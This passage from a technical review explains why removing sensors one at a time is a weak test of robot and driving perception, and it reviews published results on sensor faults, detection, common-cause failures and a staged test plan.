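| Miscalibration | Current pictures from a camera knocked 2 degrees out of line, which misplace a cup half a metre away by nearly 2 centimetres |
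| Dirt | A picture with a smear that hides part of the table |
| Intermittent contact | Normal readings interrupted by gaps or sudden false values |

A controller can pass every single-removal test and still fail when a sensor is faulty. For example, the gripper that uses its joint readings only when it has no camera image reaches the cup with either channel removed. But if someone knocks the camera and it shows a distance of 14 centimetres instead of 10, the controller drives the hand 4 centimetres too far. The joint readings still give the right distance, but the controller does not use them because it still has an image. A gripper that had always ignored its camera would stop at the right height.

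Trained controllers also react differently to missing and false readings. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded less often with a frozen picture from the outside camera than with a black one. *PredVLA* (2026) reports tests of a small robot controller in which part of the input was replaced with input from an unrelated episode. Replacing half of the visual input changed success by less than 5 points in each of three groups of LIBERO tasks. Replacing a quarter of the proprioceptive input lowered success by 4 and 6 points in two groups and by 50 in the third. Plausible but false readings can therefore do far more damage in one channel than in another, perhaps because the controller relies on some channels more than others.

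### Three steps, of which ablation usually tests one

To survive a fault, an agent has to detect that a sensor is faulty, reject its readings and act on the rest. In most ablations, the experimenter does the detecting and rejecting. Kotian and colleagues, for example, describe their forest robot as robust to "acute sensor degradation" caused by vibration, poor light or bad weather. But they tested it by switching sensors off completely, and a mask marks the missing inputs so that the network ignores them. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia's software can reconstruct the picture only if the missing camera is identified first, and Shikada and colleagues hid their robot's cameras completely. These tests measure how well an agent acts once someone else has found the fault, but not whether it can detect a fault itself, such as mud on a lens.

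Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a camera is faulty for one second in every 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the good seconds. In 1,000 seconds, it raises about 11 alarms, and about 10 of them are false. If the agent ignores the camera during every alarm, it ignores a working camera about ten times as often as a faulty one, so even a good detector is of little use to an agent that can't act on its other senses.

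An agent can also reject too much of its sensor data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) notes that earlier driving systems treat a whole sensor or a whole scene as unreliable. If dirt covers one corner of a lens, these systems may discard the clean part of the image too.

### The crossmodal compensation model

Lee and colleagues built the crossmodal compensation model (CCM), an early system that carries out all three steps. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to push a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The arm received a colour image, a depth image, force readings from its wrist, and the position and speed of its hand. CCM combines these inputs into a summary of 128 numbers, which the controller uses to choose the arm's movements.

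1. **Detect.** CCM reconstructs each input from the summary and compares the result with the actual reading. A large difference suggests a fault. If several inputs look faulty, it picks the one whose error is most unusual compared with training.
2. **Reject.** It discards that input.
3. **Correct.** It computes a new summary from the remaining inputs. In training, CCM lost one input at random at each step and learned to keep the summary close to the one it would have produced with every input, so the controller can use the new summary without retraining.

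The researchers imitated faults by covering parts of the images, rotating them or changing the lighting, and by setting the force readings to zero or adding noise to them. They compared CCM with an older method, the multimodal factorised model (MFM), after adding the same detection procedure to MFM. The table shows how often the arm inserted the peg when it kept using the faulty input and when it rejected that input. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, 50 for each of three trained controllers.

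| Faulty input | CCM, input kept | CCM, input rejected | MFM, input kept | MFM, input rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – | 100% | – |
| Colour image | 29.3% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 8.7% |
| Depth image | 0.7% | 82.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Force | 81.3% | 78.0% | 18.7% | 57.3% |

The results for MFM show that detecting a sensor fault and compensating for it are separate abilities. In a test on recorded data, MFM distinguished faulty depth images from sound ones perfectly, yet the arm almost never succeeded after MFM rejected the faulty ones. When colour images were faulty, the arm did worse if MFM rejected them, because the summary MFM substituted was less useful to the controller than the damaged image.

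CCM also provides good evidence that force can compensate for depth. Lee and colleagues trained another version without force readings, and both versions succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts when the images were sound. When the depth image was faulty and the arm rejected it, the success rate was 82.0 per cent with force and 44.7 per cent without it. The interaction term is 96.7 − 82.0 − 96.7 + 44.7 = −37.3, so force matters mainly when depth is missing. For the colour image, the term is only −2.

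The researchers suggest that the controllers may ignore force, because the arm did 3.3 points better when it kept faulty force readings than when it rejected them. That difference could easily be chance. A controller that ignored force would also have stayed near 96.7 per cent with faulty readings, but this one fell to 81.3.

The tested faults were easier to handle than many real ones. Only one input was faulty at a time, and the hand's position readings were always correct. Lee and colleagues also picked a new kind of corruption at random at every step. A frozen image or a slowly drifting sensor would probably be harder to detect, since each reading looks normal on its own. CCM might detect that a frozen image doesn't match the arm's position, but the researchers did not test this.

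### Detecting a disconnected sensor

The RAPID system of Yin and colleagues detects one kind of fault, an unplugged sensor, very reliably. It sets the flag that marks a sensor as absent, called the Physical Mask, directly from the operating system's record of the disconnection, and updates it 500 times a second. RAPID does not have to wait for readings to stop, so it can tell an unplugged sensor from a brief loss of data.

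The mask also triggers the rejection. During training, the software hid each of the robot's two channels, a wrist camera and a touch sensor, with a probability of 30 per cent by setting the network's internal features for that channel to zero. It does the same when the mask marks a sensor as absent, so the controller receives an input it has already learned to handle.

The mask records whether a device is connected, not whether its readings are correct. A frozen, dirty, delayed or misaligned camera still counts as present, as does a drifting touch sensor. Some of RAPID's sensors connect through converter boards, so a break between the board and the sensor might not show up in the mask either. If someone unplugs a camera and puts it back at a slightly different angle, it counts as fully restored, although Yin and colleagues note that a newly inserted camera needs manual calibration.

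Intermittent contact falls in between. The mask registers each disconnection, but data takes 1.0 to 1.8 seconds to arrive after a device is plugged in, and the software enforces a two-second pause to prevent rapid reconnection. A loose plug that lost contact every second could therefore keep a sensor out of use almost continuously, even if it was connected most of the time.

### Missing and faulty sensors in driving

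The most extensive measurements of both kinds of failure come from driving. Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras and a LiDAR. The models have to find cars, pedestrians and other objects in the recordings. They do not steer, so the scores don't measure whether a fault would cause a crash.

Several recent models, including the one in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), weight each sensor by its estimated reliability. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a working sensor with a faulty one can give worse results than using the working one alone. The paper's model, which gives less weight to unreliable image data, lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while an existing model lost about 5.

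*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called MoME that follows much the same three steps as CCM. It has one decoder for camera data, one for LiDAR data and one for both. For each possible object, a component called a router examines the nearby data and chooses a decoder. The researchers trained the router by removing the cameras in a third of cases and the LiDAR in another third. They never trained it on partial faults, but report that it copes with them, including a LiDAR with a narrowed field of view and cameras spattered with mud.

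Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, found that it does not cope with LiDAR crosstalk, in which laser pulses from other devices create points where there is no object. The table combines their results with those of Park and colleagues. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how completely and correctly a model finds objects.

| Model | Both sensors sound | LiDAR removed | LiDAR with crosstalk | LiDAR with random noise |
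|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 70.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 57.5 |

MoME does far better than the other two models when the LiDAR is missing and far worse when the LiDAR has crosstalk. The comparison is rough because MoME's scores for crosstalk and noise come from the second of five severity levels, while the other models' scores are averages over all five. This should favour MoME, so it can't explain its low crosstalk score, although the two sets of scores may also come from different simulations of the interference.

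The comparison within MoME is firmer, because the same researchers tested the same trained model on the same recordings. With crosstalk, the model would have scored about 32 points more if it had rejected the LiDAR. With random noise, rejecting the LiDAR would have lowered its score by about 28 points. An agent therefore has to detect abnormal readings and also judge whether they are still useful. The router probably failed under crosstalk because it had learned to recognise an absent LiDAR, and crosstalk produces plenty of LiDAR data.

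Thai and colleagues then trained small additional modules to correct the faulty data inside MoME, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The score with crosstalk rose from 10.8 to 16.3. With the LiDAR removed, it fell slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1. The method can correct faulty data but not replace missing data, so making a model better at handling one kind of failure may not help with the other.

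*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) compares three models under missing and faulty sensors. The paper's own model, also called SB-BEVFusion, was trained with both sensors, with LiDAR alone and with cameras alone. The scores also reflect how accurately a model places each object, and those for faults are averages over three levels of severity.

| Condition | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
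|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors sound | 70.3 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| LiDAR missing | 10.7 | 42.4 | 24.4 |
| Cameras missing | 53.6 | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| Fewer laser beams | 47.4 | 50.7 | 47.4 |
| Fog on the cameras | 53.0 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Motion blur | 58.5 | 53.7 | 59.1 |
| Sensors out of line | 50.1 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| Sensors out of step | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |

The ranking changes with the kind of failure. UniBEV beats BEVFusion by 32 points when the LiDAR is missing and by 12 when the cameras are, but BEVFusion does better with motion blur and out-of-sync sensors. Averaged over the five faults, the three models score 52.7, 52.5 and 53.2, so choosing a model by its performance with missing sensors would give almost no advantage against these faults. Dividing each score by the model's score with working sensors makes the order somewhat more consistent, since BEVFusion then comes last under faults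 as well, but the differences remain small.

Accuracy with working sensors doesn't reliably predict how well a model withstands sensor faults either. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six models under 16 kinds of fault and combinations of faults. Is-Fusion, the most accurate model with working sensors, kept 62 per cent of its score on average, while CMT, which started slightly lower, kept 67 per cent.

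### Failures with a common cause

Single removals are most misleading when one event can disable several sensors. Suppose a gripper's camera and touch sensor each fail in 1 per cent of attempts, and either is enough to lift a cup. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01 per cent of attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared power supply that takes out both. The chance of losing both is then:

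*0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%*

The chance of losing both sensors is now about eleven times as high, although each sensor is as reliable as before. Adding a third sensor on the same power supply would hardly help, because the 0.1 per cent chance of the supply failing would remain.

Failures of both sensors at once are rare, but they can account for a large share of failed tasks. In the example, exactly one sensor fails in about 1.8 per cent of attempts. If the gripper then drops the cup one time in ten, single failures cause a drop in 0.18 per cent of attempts. If it always drops the cup when both sensors fail, joint failures cause a drop in another 0.11 per cent. Joint failures therefore cause 38 per cent of the drops due to faults, although they make up only 6 per cent of the attempts with a fault.

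Weather is a common cause of sensor failure outdoors. Fog scatters a LiDAR's pulses and hides objects from a camera. Liu and colleagues simulated fog and snow in both sensors at once. Snow was the worst condition for models that map lane boundaries and crossings. Their scores fell from 62–75 to 19–24, because snow covers road markings and weakens the laser's reflections.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) credits a clean LiDAR with compensating for covered cameras. But BEVFusion may have relied mostly on its LiDAR from the start, since Essl and colleagues report scores of 53.6 with LiDAR alone and 10.7 with cameras alone. Either way, the result depends on a clean LiDAR, and weather that covers the cameras may also degrade the LiDAR.

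Darkness disables only the colour camera, but any further failure at night leaves the agent without at least two sensors at once. Shared wiring can also make otherwise unrelated sensors fail together. RAPID, for example, connects its devices through a USB hub. If the hub failed, the Physical Mask would correctly mark every sensor on it as absent, but the controller would have no sensor data to act on.

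A shared clock can cause a fault that is harder to detect. Suppose a car is approaching a parked car at 20 metres a second, and its camera and LiDAR readings both arrive 0.2 seconds late. Both sensors place the parked car 4 metres farther away than it is. Because their readings agree, a detector that looks for disagreement between sensors finds no fault.

Faults that do little harm separately can do serious harm together, even when they are unrelated. In tests by Liu and colleagues, losing either some camera views or most of the LiDAR's echoes had little effect on object-detection models, but losing both at once substantially reduced performance. The cameras and the LiDAR had apparently been compensating for each other.

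### From removals to realistic faults

A test plan can begin with the cheapest experiments and use their results to choose the more expensive ones.

1. **Single removals.** The experimenter removes each sensor from the trained agent, using several replacement values. A large loss identifies a sensor that has no adequate backup.
2. **Joint removals.** The experimenter removes sensors in combination, starting with those that share a power supply, a cable, a clock or a weakness to the same weather. If performance collapses, the agent has no protection against that common cause, however well it did in the single removals.
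3. **Single faults.** The experimenter freezes, delays, shifts or dirties one sensor's readings without telling the agent.
4. **Shared faults.** The experimenter applies one cause to every sensor it would affect, such as simulated fog in both the camera and the LiDAR, or the same delay in both.
5. **Physical faults.** On the real robot, the experimenter smears the lens, loosens a plug, knocks the camera or dims the lights.

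The effect of a sensor fault can be broken down by comparing an agent's scores with the sensor working, with the sensor removed, and with the faulty sensor left in place. The drop from the first score to the second comes from losing the information, and any further drop to the third comes from acting on false readings. For MoME with LiDAR crosstalk, these drops are 29 and 32 points. For CCM with a faulty depth image, they are 15 and 81 points if nothing rejects the image. An ablation measures only the first drop, so in both cases it would miss more than half of the possible loss.

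Tests also need to cover several levels of fault severity, because a test at one mild level can miss a sharp drop in performance. Liu and colleagues found that object detection held steady as they reduced visibility in fog from 300 metres to 150, then dropped sharply at 50 metres. It also held steady and then dropped sharply as frozen frames became more frequent.

The fault should begin partway through some attempts and last for different lengths of time, as in tests that remove a sensor. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) describes a way to do this in simulation. It runs an attempt without a fault, then repeats the same movements from the same starting position until image noise and partial occlusion begin. Any difference between the two runs before that point would mean the test is flawed. It also compares a controller that always receives restored images with one that receives them only when a quality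 check finds a problem, which helps show whether restoring images does harm when there is no fault.

In the gripper example, both sensors fail about once in 900 attempts, so waiting for natural failures would take too long. The experimenter has to cause the failures and then weight the results by how often each fault occurs in service, which maintenance records can help to estimate. Some attempts should have no fault, and the agent should not be able to tell in advance which ones, so that the experimenter can count how often it rejects a working sensor.
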